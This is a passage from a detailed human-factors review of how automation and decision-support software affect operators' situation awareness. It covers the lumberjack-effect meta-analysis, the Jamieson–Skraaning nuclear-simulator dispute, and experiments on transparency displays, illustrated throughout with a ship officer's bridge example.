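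This result suggests that software can weaken understanding even when it makes no recommendations. Students' awareness had already fallen when the software only helped them acquire and analyse information, the kind of processing that sellers describe as providing situation awareness. This may be because students no longer had to search for vessels and compare their movements, which had kept them informed, so adding recommendations caused little further loss.

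*Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (Tatasciore et al., 2022) compared software that recommended decisions with software that carried them out itself. In a submarine simulation, students identified vessels, marked where each would pass closest and dived when necessary. When the software acted by itself, their awareness was no lower than without automation. But they were less likely than students who received recommendations to notice when the software began to misidentify vessels. Students who received recommendations had to respond to each one before anything happened.

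Awareness scores again did not reveal the weakness. A student can correctly answer questions about where the vessels are without knowing that the software has started to make mistakes. Testing whether operators can supervise a system therefore requires questions about the system as well. The students were also new to the work and spent only a short time on it, so neither experiment can show how years of relying on recommendations would affect a professional.

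### Where the freed attention goes

Automation that saves effort frees people's attention for other things. Driving is a good test of how they use that attention, because cars have automated the task in steps. Adaptive cruise control manages speed and the distance to the car in front, and highly automated driving also steers.

*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload and situation awareness* (De Winter and colleagues, 2014) reviews studies of both systems. On a scale from 0 to 100, drivers rated their workload at 43.5 when driving manually, 38.6 with cruise control and 22.7 when the car also steered. In 12 studies that gave drivers extra tasks on a screen in the car, cruise control raised the number of tasks they completed by 12 per cent, and highly automated driving raised it by 161 per cent. Drivers using cruise control have to keep looking at the road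 because they still steer, whereas drivers can look away when the car steers for them.

The effect of automation on awareness depended on what drivers did with the attention it freed. Drivers who were instructed or otherwise motivated to look for objects around them were more aware than when driving manually, while those busy with something unrelated to driving were less aware. If researchers tell drivers to watch the road during a test, they will therefore measure a benefit that owners who use their phones in the car may never get.

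A later review of 129 studies by Bo Zhang, de Winter and others (2019) found that drivers who had been holding a device or doing another task that needed their eyes were slower to take back control when they had to. This fits the earlier result, although taking the wheel quickly doesn't prove that a driver understands what is happening on the road.

When automation takes over part of a job, people don't always give the attention it frees to the rest of their work. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested 12 professional pilots in a cockpit simulator. They tracked a course and monitored their instruments by hand while a computer helped with targeting. In one version, the computer found the target and the pilot released the weapon. In the other, the computer did both. The pilots had less to do in the second version, but they responded more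 slowly to their instruments. Releasing the weapon themselves may have kept them alert in the first version.

A tool can also take up the attention it was meant to free. Willems and Heiney gave 16 air traffic controllers software that predicted conflicts between aircraft and let them try out solutions. The controllers worked in two positions, one directing aircraft by radar and the other assisting and planning ahead. With more automation, those in the assisting position looked less at the radar and more at the tool. Awareness fell overall as automation increased, but the results varied among measures, and on some of them limited automation was worse than the full version. The controllers were also new to the software, so some of the decline may have come from having to learn it.

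If software plots the courses and a ship's officer has to use the time it saves to do paperwork, she will probably know less about the sea than she did when she plotted the courses herself.

### The automation conundrum

Generalising from several decades of this research, Endsley argued in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when they need to. She called this the automation conundrum. In *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), she predicted that it "will undermine performance and safety in many applications" as long as success requires people to oversee these systems and intervene.

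This is a tendency with exceptions. Awareness was higher under some of the more automated arrangements in Endsley's own experiment with Kaber, and also in the studies of motivated drivers. The conundrum also doesn't imply that better automation makes accidents more common. Suppose an old system gives 100 bad recommendations in 10,000, and the officer catches 80 and follows 20. A new system gives only 10 bad ones in 10,000, but she has grown less attentive and catches 3. She now follows 7 bad recommendations instead of 20.

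The improvement is not guaranteed, though. If the new system gave 40 bad recommendations and she caught the same proportion, 28 would get through, and the ship would be in more danger than before even though the software was much more accurate. In either case, a safety argument that assumes she will still catch 80 per cent of the errors is wrong, and the right figure can only be found by testing with the new system.

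Endsley extended the argument to artificial intelligence in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Earlier automation mostly took over physical work and fixed procedures, whereas AI takes over the thinking people use to understand a situation. A system that keeps learning is also harder to understand, because its behaviour may change after users have got used to it. The more capable the system is, the harder it is for users to see its limits and compensate for them. She adds that natural-sounding communication makes it harder to judge how trustworthy a system is.

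She also wrote that AI was not yet intelligent enough for many of its intended uses. That claim has dated quickly, but the conundrum doesn't depend on it, because the conundrum predicts that supervision will get harder as the systems improve. The point about language is more conjectural than the findings on vigilance or passive processing, but it could easily apply on the bridge. A model that recommends the turn across the nets might add a clear paragraph of reasons that would all be sound if the trawler were free to move. The officer would then have the answer and the reasoning without having worked through the problem herself, and nothing in the paragraph would prompt her to look for the trawler's lights.

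## Does more automation mean less awareness? The pooled evidence and the dispute

Endsley and Kiris found that people understood less when a computer chose for them, while Endsley and Kaber found that people were more aware when it did. Most experiments of this kind are small, so chance may explain some of the disagreement. Pooling them should give a more reliable answer. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

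The lumberjack effect is a proposed trade-off in which more automation helps more in routine use but hurts more when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), explain the name with the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

Suppose one bridge system only draws tracks and another also recommends turns. If the lumberjack effect is real, an officer who gets recommendations will do better while the systems work than one who gets only tracks, but worse if both systems fail in a crowded strait. The supposed reason is lost awareness, because the officer with recommendations has been attending to other work and knows less about the ships around her when she has to take over.

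### Turning experiments into ranks

Few of the 18 experiments came with effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues could not average them. They used ranks instead. Suppose an experiment compares three systems, and the most automated one gives significantly better routine performance than the other two, which do not differ significantly from each other. The best system gets rank 3, and the other two share ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5:

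| Degree of automation | Rank for performance |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 |

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. It looks at every pair of systems. A pair agrees if the more automated system also has the higher performance rank, and disagrees if it has the lower one. Here two pairs agree, none disagree and one is tied on performance. The formula is:

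τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(pairs not tied on degree × pairs not tied on performance)

τ = (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) = 0.816

Onnasch and colleagues calculated tau for each outcome in each experiment, averaged the results, and tested whether each average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Published one-tailed *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
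| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Manual performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

These averages show how consistently an outcome rose or fell with automation, but not by how much. If an experiment compares two systems and one is significantly faster, tau is 1 whether the difference is three seconds or three minutes. If the difference is not significant, the experiment contributes a zero, even if it had too few participants to detect any but a very large effect. Some of the correlations compare automation with manual work, which counted as the lowest degree of automation.

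The result for routine performance is still convincing. Performance rose with automation in 12 of the 16 experiments and fell in only one. There is less evidence on failures, but in five of the nine experiments people coped worse with them after working with more automation, and only one showed a noticeable effect in the opposite direction.

The workload result is weaker than a one-tailed *p* of 0.056 suggests. The 12 published values give a one-tailed *p* of about 0.11, and two of the experiments found that workload rose strongly with automation.

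Endsley and Kiris had suggested that a medium level of automation might keep most of the benefits and avoid most of the drawbacks. Onnasch and colleagues found no such level. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, so a designer would have to weigh better routine performance against worse recovery.

### Eleven experiments on awareness

Awareness fell as automation increased in five of the eleven experiments that measured it (taus of −1, −0.91, −0.84, −0.71 and −0.63), did not change significantly in four (taus of 0), and rose in two (taus of 0.26 and 0.60). Both experiments in which it rose were by Endsley and Kaber.

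The published *p* of 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05, comes from a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction. That is defensible for testing the lumberjack effect, where the prediction is a loss of awareness. But a buyer who wants to know whether automation raises or lowers awareness needs a two-tailed test, which checks both directions and doubles *p* to about 0.10.

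Even the one-tailed result is fragile. Recalculating it from the eleven published values gives *p* = 0.0503, just over the 0.05 threshold. The difference is trivial, but it shows that the label "significant" means little here. Leaving out the experiment with a tau of −1, which was unpublished at the time of the analysis, raises the one-tailed *p* to about 0.10. Onnasch and colleagues themselves advised caution about the link between automation and lost awareness because they had few studies.

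Their measures of awareness are also a problem. Besides direct tests such as SAGAT and self-ratings, they used errors as a measure, such as following wrong advice or missing something the automation had not flagged. If the officer follows a recommended turn across the trawler's nets, this method counts her error as a sign of lost awareness. She may not have known that the trawler was fishing. But she may have seen its lights and assumed that the software had allowed for them, in which case she understood the scene and trusted the software too much.

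Counting errors as lost awareness is also circular in the way Flach warned about. The lumberjack effect is supposed to explain errors by a loss of awareness, so the errors can't also be evidence for that loss.

In the pooled evidence, awareness tends to fall as automation increases, but there are too many exceptions for a designer to apply this as a rule to a particular system.

### A boundary between analysis and recommendation

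Onnasch and colleagues then looked for conditions that strengthened the trade-off. They found that it was stronger in six experiments that compared software that only gathers or analyses information with software that also selects actions. In these experiments, tau averaged 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure.

They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to automation failures when the automation takes over some of the decisions about what to do. They reasoned that choosing an action keeps a person aware, much as producing a word helps a person remember it. They recommended that operators keep some part in making decisions and carrying them out if recovering from failures was a serious concern.

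The advice is sensible, but −0.90 is weak evidence for it. Only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after a failure, with taus of −1 and −0.82, and Onnasch and Manzey worked on both. They and their colleagues also found the boundary after the fact, having checked whether training, expertise, the number of tasks and display design made a difference. A researcher who tries several ways of dividing a small set of studies is likely to find one that looks important. The boundary is a good hypothesis to test in new experiments, but these six can't confirm it.

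The awareness results do not show the boundary either. Three of the six experiments measured awareness. One found a loss and two found no significant change. The three have an average tau of −0.24, slightly weaker than the average for all eleven. This fits the later submarine experiment by Tatasciore, Loft and colleagues, in which awareness fell when software only analysed information and fell no further when it recommended decisions. If there is a boundary, it may concern how well people recover rather than how much they know.

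### Students and professionals

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that such results should not guide the design of complex workplaces. They had spent years running experiments in nuclear control room simulators, including the one on ecological displays.

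They looked separately at the four experiments without student participants. Three had measured awareness, and none of those had found a significant change. Onnasch and colleagues had reported that expertise made no difference to the trade-off, but their data included so few experts that they could hardly have detected a difference.

The objection is right about the gap in the evidence, but it does not show that professionals keep their awareness. One of the three experiments tested military personnel who were not experts in the task. Another tested active-duty personnel whose expertise only partly matched a futuristic task. Only the third, by Metzger and Parasuraman, tested professionals on something like their own job, air traffic control. Its zero means that the researchers found no significant difference, which does not show that there was none.

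Removing all three from the pool leaves eight experiments with students, and the average tau for awareness becomes −0.40. Jamieson and Skraaning expected a result like this. They accepted that the lumberjack effect might predict what happens in simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but objected to applying it to work that takes years to learn.

Jamieson and Skraaning also objected to the idea of a degree of automation. In the laboratory, a researcher can build one system that does everything another does and more, but real workplaces contain many automatic devices that people use in different combinations. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that had told their pilots to think of cockpit automation as a single series of levels. The airlines gave this up because pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions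 on and off independently, so the combinations don't form a single series.

Jamieson and Skraaning had met the same difficulty themselves. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, their 2018 presentation, describes how specialists sorted six realistic nuclear scenarios into high and low automation for a 1998 experiment. When the two researchers later tried to reproduce the sorting by counting and timing the activity of controllers, protections and automatic programs, they could justify almost any ranking. A buyer therefore often can't say which of two real products is "more automated", and so can't use the lumberjack effect to choose between them. This difficulty doesn't undermine comparisons between a system and a version of it with more functions.

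### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tests the effect on professionals using data from a 2002 experiment in which licensed crews operated a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, ran the experiment for other purposes.

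The automation was software that helped operators work through written procedures. Each crew worked in four conditions, one by hand and three with increasing help from the software. At first, the main task was a routine test of the pressure relief system, which involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The software could not go on to the next step, and the operators were supposed to notice the problem and close a block valve to stop the flow.

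Other problems followed, such as a leak or a failed pump, and the relief system came into use again. It came into use once more when the reactor finally shut down automatically. A crew that had not dealt with the stuck valve therefore faced its consequences repeatedly. The solution was not obvious, and some crews found it early, some late and some not at all.

More automation did not significantly change the operators' response times, performance or perceived workload. Their awareness scores rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

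The size of the rise needs care. Jamieson and Skraaning give it an effect size of 0.30, meaning that the degree of automation accounted for 30 per cent of the relevant variation in scores. This figure comes from a test for a straight-line trend across the four conditions. Their general test of whether the conditions differed at all gave *F*(3, 63) = 2.68, with a *p* of about 0.05. The corresponding effect size is:

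(3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63) = 0.11

The trend test is legitimate because the conditions had a natural order and the lumberjack effect predicts a trend across that order. But the evidence for a rise is weaker than 0.30 suggests. The 63 in the test also implies that the analysis treated 22 operators as separate cases, although they worked in eight crews. Members of a crew see the same events and talk to each other, so their scores are probably not independent, which would make the result even less certain.

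When Jamieson and Skraaning added the experiment to their table of studies with professionals, they gave its awareness result a tau of 1. Under the rules of the 2014 meta-analysis, an experiment with four conditions gets a tau of 1 only if every pair of conditions differs significantly. That would require a far larger overall effect than they found, so the value seems to reflect the trend. Even with this generous value added to the other eleven, the average rises only from −0.29 to −0.19.

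Other studies from the same research programme also failed to show the expected harm. In a 2002 experiment at the French power company EDF's simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect awareness, workload or performance after a failure. These null results are weak evidence, because the experiment seems to have had only six participants, most of them engineers rather than licensed operators, and they did not have to use the software.

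In 2009 researchers at Halden studied operators while automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. They searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of events and picked out 17 probable cases for specialists to examine. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur. But this part of the study was exploratory and covered only high automation, so it could not show whether operators would have done better with less automation.

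### Whether the software ever failed

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal *Human Factors*. They welcomed a study with professionals but argued that it had not tested the lumberjack effect.

Wickens and colleagues objected mainly that the valve had failed while the software kept working. The effect concerns what happens when people lose help they have come to rely on, or when that help becomes wrong, and neither happened in the simulator. They pointed out that working software that helps with faults might well make people better at handling them.

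This objection holds for the most dangerous kind of failure. On the bridge, the equivalent of the stuck valve would be an engine that didn't respond while the navigation software was working properly. Coping with that is different from noticing that the software has recommended a turn across somebody's nets. The experiment is still relevant, though, because the software stopped at a step it couldn't complete and the operators had to work out the rest. If more automation had badly weakened their understanding of the plant, it should have shown then.

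Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of various plant readings from 1 to 6, and the researchers scored whether the ratings agreed with those of experts. An officer taking a similar test after her watch might correctly say that a trawler's lights are very important, but she could know this from her training without having looked at the lights that night. In SAGAT, the question would instead be whether the trawler was fishing.

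The measure does miss what operators knew about the plant at a given moment, which is a serious gap. But general knowledge can't easily explain the higher scores, because the same operators worked in all four conditions and knew no more about nuclear plants in one than in another. If the rise was not chance, more automation may have given them time to think about which readings mattered. That would be a gain in one part of comprehension, and it could occur even if they knew less about the readings themselves.

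A further criticism was that eight crews were too few to support a claim of no effect. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of that difference across crews. That is a very large effect, so the original null results for performance are weak evidence that there was no effect.

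In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion. They answered the criticism about the number of crews well, by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. By their calculation, this gave the test a power of 0.94. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or performance (*p* = 0.70). This makes a large effect unlikely in scenarios of this kind, though more data on working software can't show what happens when the software fails.

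They also complained of a double standard, since the 2014 meta-analysis had accepted errors as a measure of awareness. They were right, because an expert's rating of which readings mattered is at least as close to awareness as an error is. But both measures are weak, so both sides have less evidence about awareness than they claimed.

Finally, Wickens and colleagues pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off. They also noted that the operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. With more automation, operators reported more difficulty carrying out the procedures and worse cooperation with the software. The effect sizes were 0.20 for difficulty and 0.41 for cooperation. Both come from the general test of differences, so the comparable figure for awareness is 0.11.

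Jamieson and Skraaning thought the ratings might reflect unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation. That is possible, and self-ratings are poor evidence of awareness. But the operators were reporting how hard they found their work, which people can judge much better than their own awareness. Their reports show that a design can make experienced people feel they are losing control of the task even when performance is unchanged, but not that the operators knew less about the plant.

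### Endsley's criticism and the meaning of failure

Endsley criticized the experiment in 2024, partly repeating earlier objections to the awareness measure and the number of crews. She added that operators questioned after a scenario may answer with hindsight, since they already know how events turned out.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the stuck valve had kept causing trouble throughout the scenario, so operators did not have to recall a single event from long before. They also said that nobody had adequately validated any awareness measure for process control. Their own measure, a questionnaire, was meant to capture some of what an earlier eye-tracking measure had captured. The eye-tracking measure had correlated with a question-based test at about 0.5 in magnitude. Their reply about memory is reasonable, but their reply about validity is weaker, because a correlation for the eye-tracking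 measure doesn't validate the questionnaire that replaced it. Hindsight also remains a problem, because an operator who has repeatedly watched a stuck valve cause trouble knows by the end that it mattered.

Endsley also mistakenly treated overlapping margins of error around the average scores as a reason to doubt the rise in awareness. If three operators score 40, 60 and 80 with little automation and 45, 65 and 85 with more, the two sets of scores overlap almost completely, but every operator has improved by five points. When the same people work in every condition, the test concerns each person's change, so overlapping margins do not show that the change was due to chance.

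She also said that the operators had only one task at a time, which matters because automation is most likely to draw attention away when other work competes for it. But problems accumulated in the scenarios, and operators had to handle several at once. Her concern that the order of the conditions might have affected the results is slightly stronger. The researchers randomised the order, which prevents a systematic bias, but with eight crews a random order can easily be unbalanced.

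Endsley's criticism was one of 15 commentaries on a broader article, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), in which Skraaning and Jamieson took on the objection that their software had never failed. They argued that researchers often define automation failure too narrowly, as a fault in the automation itself, or so broadly that it covers any misunderstanding between people and machines. They used three aviation events to show what the narrow definition leaves out. They then distinguished three kinds of failure:

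- Elementary failures, in which an automatic function breaks down or loses power.
- Systemic failures, in which the automation works as designed but produces a bad result, for example because a sensor has fed it false data.
- Breakdowns of interaction, in which the design misleads its users, for example by hiding which mode it is in.

In 2009, a faulty altimeter on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 wrongly indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground while it was still approaching Amsterdam. The automatic throttle cut the power, as it was designed to do for a landing, and the aircraft crashed. The automation as a whole had clearly not worked, even though the throttle's logic had not malfunctioned.

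The broader definition is an improvement and covers the trawler with the wrongly set transmitter, where the navigation software works perfectly but still recommends the wrong turn. Experiments seldom include failures like this. Kanaan and Donmez examined 164 studies of automated driving and found only two with a systemic failure. Most participants in laboratory studies encounter random faults, which give them no chance to learn when the automation is likely to go wrong. An experienced officer, however, might learn that her software is unreliable near fishing grounds.

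But even under the broader definition, the nuclear experiment is not the missing test. After part of the plant failed, the software stopped rather than acting on false data or giving misleading advice. Stopping is a comparatively safe way for automation to reach its limits, because people can see that they are needed. The lumberjack effect is most worrying when automation keeps running past its limits, and the experiment did not test that case.

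### Newer experiments

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had people manage simulated air traffic with one of two degrees of help in detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, people who had been working with the lower degree resolved it faster. The help itself failed, as Wickens and colleagues had demanded of such tests. The result supports the lumberjack effect's prediction about failure, but response speed is not a measure of awareness.

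*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examines the use of simple and more advanced automation together, a combination that many products offer. The simple software highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, while the advanced automation also helped with the task. Having both could help when only the advanced automation failed. When the highlighting failed too, people were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. A buyer therefore can't treat a display that only highlights as a safe backup for one that recommends, especially if both depend on the same data.

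The ship experiment by Müller-Plath and colleagues shows more precisely what an operator may lose. When the autopilot was on, the clearest loss was in projection. Participants were worse at saying how far away the next waypoint was and how the course would change there. Their overall scores for perception and comprehension did not fall significantly, though they were worse at saying how many vessels were close. All 16 participants were students without a boating licence, so the experiment provides no evidence about professionals, although the researchers say that students and officers behaved similarly in their earlier work.

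Forgetting the next turn may be reasonable when the autopilot will make it, but it becomes dangerous if the autopilot fails just before the turn. Losing count of nearby vessels is harder to justify, because the autopilot in the experiment only followed a route. The students also remembered buildings on the shore slightly better with the autopilot on, possibly because they had more attention free to look at them, but nobody tested whether that difference was due to chance.

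In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a newer study of a related question, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 qualified US Army aviators on simultaneous laboratory tasks, using SAGAT among other measures. A system estimated each pilot's workload and could turn on automation to help. In some sessions pilots decided whether to accept the help, and in others the system imposed it.

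Pilots understood the situation much better when they could decide whether to accept the system's help, with an effect size of 0.58. The experiment did not compare degrees of automation, so it can't settle the dispute, but it does suggest that professionals' awareness depends on how a system takes over work as well as on how much it takes over. A ship's officer who agrees to hand over the steering has a reason to check the traffic first, but if the system takes over without her agreement, she may have been looking at something else. However, if the pilots sometimes declined the help, they also did more of the work themselves, which could account for some of the difference.

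## Whether explanations restore understanding

If people understand less because a machine does work they used to do, an obvious remedy is to show them that work. Human factors specialists call this transparency, which means showing the user what an automated system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. With a transparent system, the ship's officer might benefit from recommended turns and still understand the traffic around her. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes this prospect as a potential "free lunch".

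Engineers in some fields use "transparent" to mean nearly the opposite, a system that works so smoothly that its user doesn't notice it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed. The aircraft's MCAS software could push its nose down without a command from the pilots, and emails between the developers and the regulator show that the developers deliberately hid the software from the pilots.

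### Three tiers of explanation

The best-known guide to what a system should show is the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and others at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It has three tiers, modelled on Endsley's three levels of awareness, and each tier adds to the one before. On the bridge, they might look like this:

| Tier | What the display shows | Example |
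| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The system's state, goal and plan | Turn 40 degrees to starboard in two minutes to keep clear of the tanker |
| 2 | Its reasoning | The tanker is on a collision course, and the trawler is free to manoeuvre |
| 3 | The expected result and its uncertainty | The ship will pass a mile behind the tanker if the tanker holds its speed |

Suppose the trawler's crew have again forgotten to set their transmitter to show that they are fishing. The second tier now shows the false assumption behind the recommendation, and an officer who has seen the trawler's lights will recognise it. But if the officer hasn't looked, the explanation will seem sensible even though the recommended turn is dangerous.

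Knowing that the software treats the trawler as free to manoeuvre is knowledge about the software, which is different from knowing that the trawler actually has its nets out. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (2026) makes the same distinction for fighter pilots, who it says need to understand both the situation and the system. An officer can gain one kind of knowledge and lose the other. If she spends her watch reading the explanation panel, she may be able to explain every recommendation, and so score highly on a test about only the system, yet miss a small boat that the radar hasn't detected.

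### What people learn from the displays

van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Nine measured situation awareness, and their results showed either an improvement or no effect. That is encouraging, but 12 of the 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the task, and the reporting varied too much for the reviewers to pool the sizes of the effects. Six experiments had people accept or reject a system's proposals, which is the arrangement closest to decision support. Only one of the six measured awareness. It found an improvement with SAGAT and none with self-ratings.

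A later meta-analysis by Sargent and others, as summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found that transparency produced a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed. Transparency also increased people's awareness and their dependence on the automation.

How much awareness seems to improve depends heavily on the questions. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 students monitor a simulated robot vehicle that accompanied a squad of soldiers. One group saw only the state of the robot's resources, such as its battery. Another also saw zones that would help or hinder the robot, such as rough ground, and a third saw forecasts and uncertainty as well. These are the average scores on four of the eight questions:

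| Question | Status only | With zones | With zones and forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which resources are currently green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| When did the status last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 61% | 88% | 89% |
| Why did the resources fall? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

The large differences are on the questions about zones and causes, which the status-only display did not cover. Boyce and colleagues left those questions out because they thought it unfair to compare all three groups on them. The abstract reports no significant differences in awareness. The detailed results include a significant overall test (*p* = 0.014) on four questions that every group could answer, but the groups did not differ significantly on any single question, and their averages were 78, 78 and 76 per cent. Students who saw reasons could evidently report them. There is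 little sign that the reasons helped them know anything else, although with 15 students in each group only a large benefit would have been easy to detect.

In a later experiment, Selkowitz and others found better awareness when a display added reasons and predictions. Bhaskara (2017) reports in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* that the gain disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty, perhaps because there was too much to take in. Skraaning and colleagues describe the effects in that experiment as small. They print them as 0.6 to 0.7, which would be very large, so they probably mean 0.06 to 0.07. They also found that designers had put the same kind of information in different tiers, so two tests of "tier 2" might not test the same thing. They reasonably concluded that it was too early to call the SAT model validated.

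### Nuclear operators and ships' navigators

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested transparency on licensed crews in full nuclear plant simulators. In the first two, displays showed what the automatic controls of individual components were doing, often beside the component on the screen. Operators responded faster, noticed more problems and found the work less complex. They rated their own awareness no higher in the first experiment, where the feedback covered only which equipment had failed, but higher in the second, where spoken feedback also gave the reason. These were only self-ratings, but the better detection of problems suggests a real benefit.

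In the third experiment, automation ran the whole plant while separate displays showed what the automation was doing and had done. Operators' awareness did not improve, and they noticed fewer deviations in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not keep up with both the plant and the automation, and that the extra screens drew their attention. If so, the explanations made operators less aware of the plant.

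*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to the officer's bridge. In 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, 34 ships' navigators interpreted the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Four versions of the display gave different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes how the displays were developed from observations and interviews with 11 navigators and design workshops with five.

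More transparency improved the navigators' awareness without adding to their workload. Complex traffic normally made comprehension worse, and transparency cancelled that effect. This is some of the best evidence for explanations, because the participants were professionals working on a problem from their own job. But the improvement was in comprehending the system's reasoning. A navigator who understands why the system recommends a turn has learned something useful about the traffic if the system has assessed it correctly.

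### Whether explanations expose mistakes

An explanation matters most when the recommendation is wrong. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions. In each mission, they chose between two uncrewed vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle. Software recommended one of the two and was right 75 per cent of the time.

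In every mission, the display showed how much weight the software gave to each factor. In half of them, it also showed how the software had calculated each score, which made the software's mistakes visible. For example, if the software had not accounted for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was on the map but missing from the chart.

Half the students also received a label showing the software's confidence in each recommendation. Among those who did not, the fuller explanation raised acceptance of correct recommendations from 85 to 91 per cent but did not significantly change rejection of wrong ones, which went from 72 to 73 per cent. In 100 missions, with 75 correct recommendations and 25 wrong ones, students accepted about 68 correct ones instead of 64, and rejected about 18 wrong ones with or without the fuller explanation.

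The explanations helped students tell good advice from bad. Correct acceptances rose from 85 to 91 per cent, while correct rejections, which had been 72 per cent, did not fall. In the standard model of such choices, if the students had only become more willing to agree, the same rise in correct acceptances would have lowered correct rejections to about 61 per cent. But the students improved only at accepting good advice. An officer who already follows good recommendations would gain little, and would be no more likely to refuse when the system recommends a turn across the nets.

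Other experiments have had mixed results on whether transparency helps people reject wrong proposals. Three of the studies in the 2022 review found that it helped people reject wrong proposals as well as accept correct ones. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong proposals. Their own experiment did not measure situation awareness, so it can't show whether students who caught a mistake understood the mission better.

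The confidence labels did not help overall. "Highly confident" meant that the software was right 90 per cent of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent. Students rejected 74 per cent of the wrong recommendations labelled "somewhat confident" but only 64 per cent of those labelled "highly confident", because the higher label made them check less.

McGuirl and Sarter had found a benefit from confidence information in 2006, when they tested pilots with a system that gave advice about ice on the aircraft. The accuracy of the low-confidence advice probably explains the difference. Their system was right only 25 per cent of the time when it reported low confidence, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting that advice. If low-confidence advice is right 60 per cent of the time, a person with no other information should still accept it, so the label alone gives no reason to change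 the decision.

### Explanations without a recommendation

In most of these experiments, the explanation came with a recommendation, so it is hard to tell which of the two affected people. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested them separately. In a similar vehicle task, 142 students received either no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount, and each student did half the missions with recommendations and half without. After each choice, students who had extra information also had to judge whether it was accurate.

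They judged this correctly 94 per cent of the time without recommendations and 93 per cent with them. The difference is statistically significant and fits the idea that people examine information less closely once they have an answer, but it is too small to matter much in practice. Choices were 89 per cent accurate with recommendations and 85 per cent accurate without them. Extra information improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it, but that interaction was not statistically significant.

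The high rate of correct judgements is perhaps the more useful result. Students could find errors in an explanation when they were asked to look and had up to 60 seconds, instead of the 25 seconds in the 2024 experiment. The software was also right more often than in 2024, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. A bridge system that prompted the officer to confirm one assumption, such as whether the trawler is fishing, might help her more than one that only displayed ten assumptions, but neither experiment tested this.

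The form of the explanation may also matter. Daronnat's *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (2022) found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on people than prescriptive ones in an online task built on the SAT levels.

### Whether the explanation matches the computation

Software that decides by adding up scores can display that calculation. A deep neural network's decisions come from millions of numbers that mean nothing to a user such as a driver, so many methods produce an explanation afterwards, through a process separate from the one that made the decision. The explanation may be correct, but these methods do not guarantee that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision.

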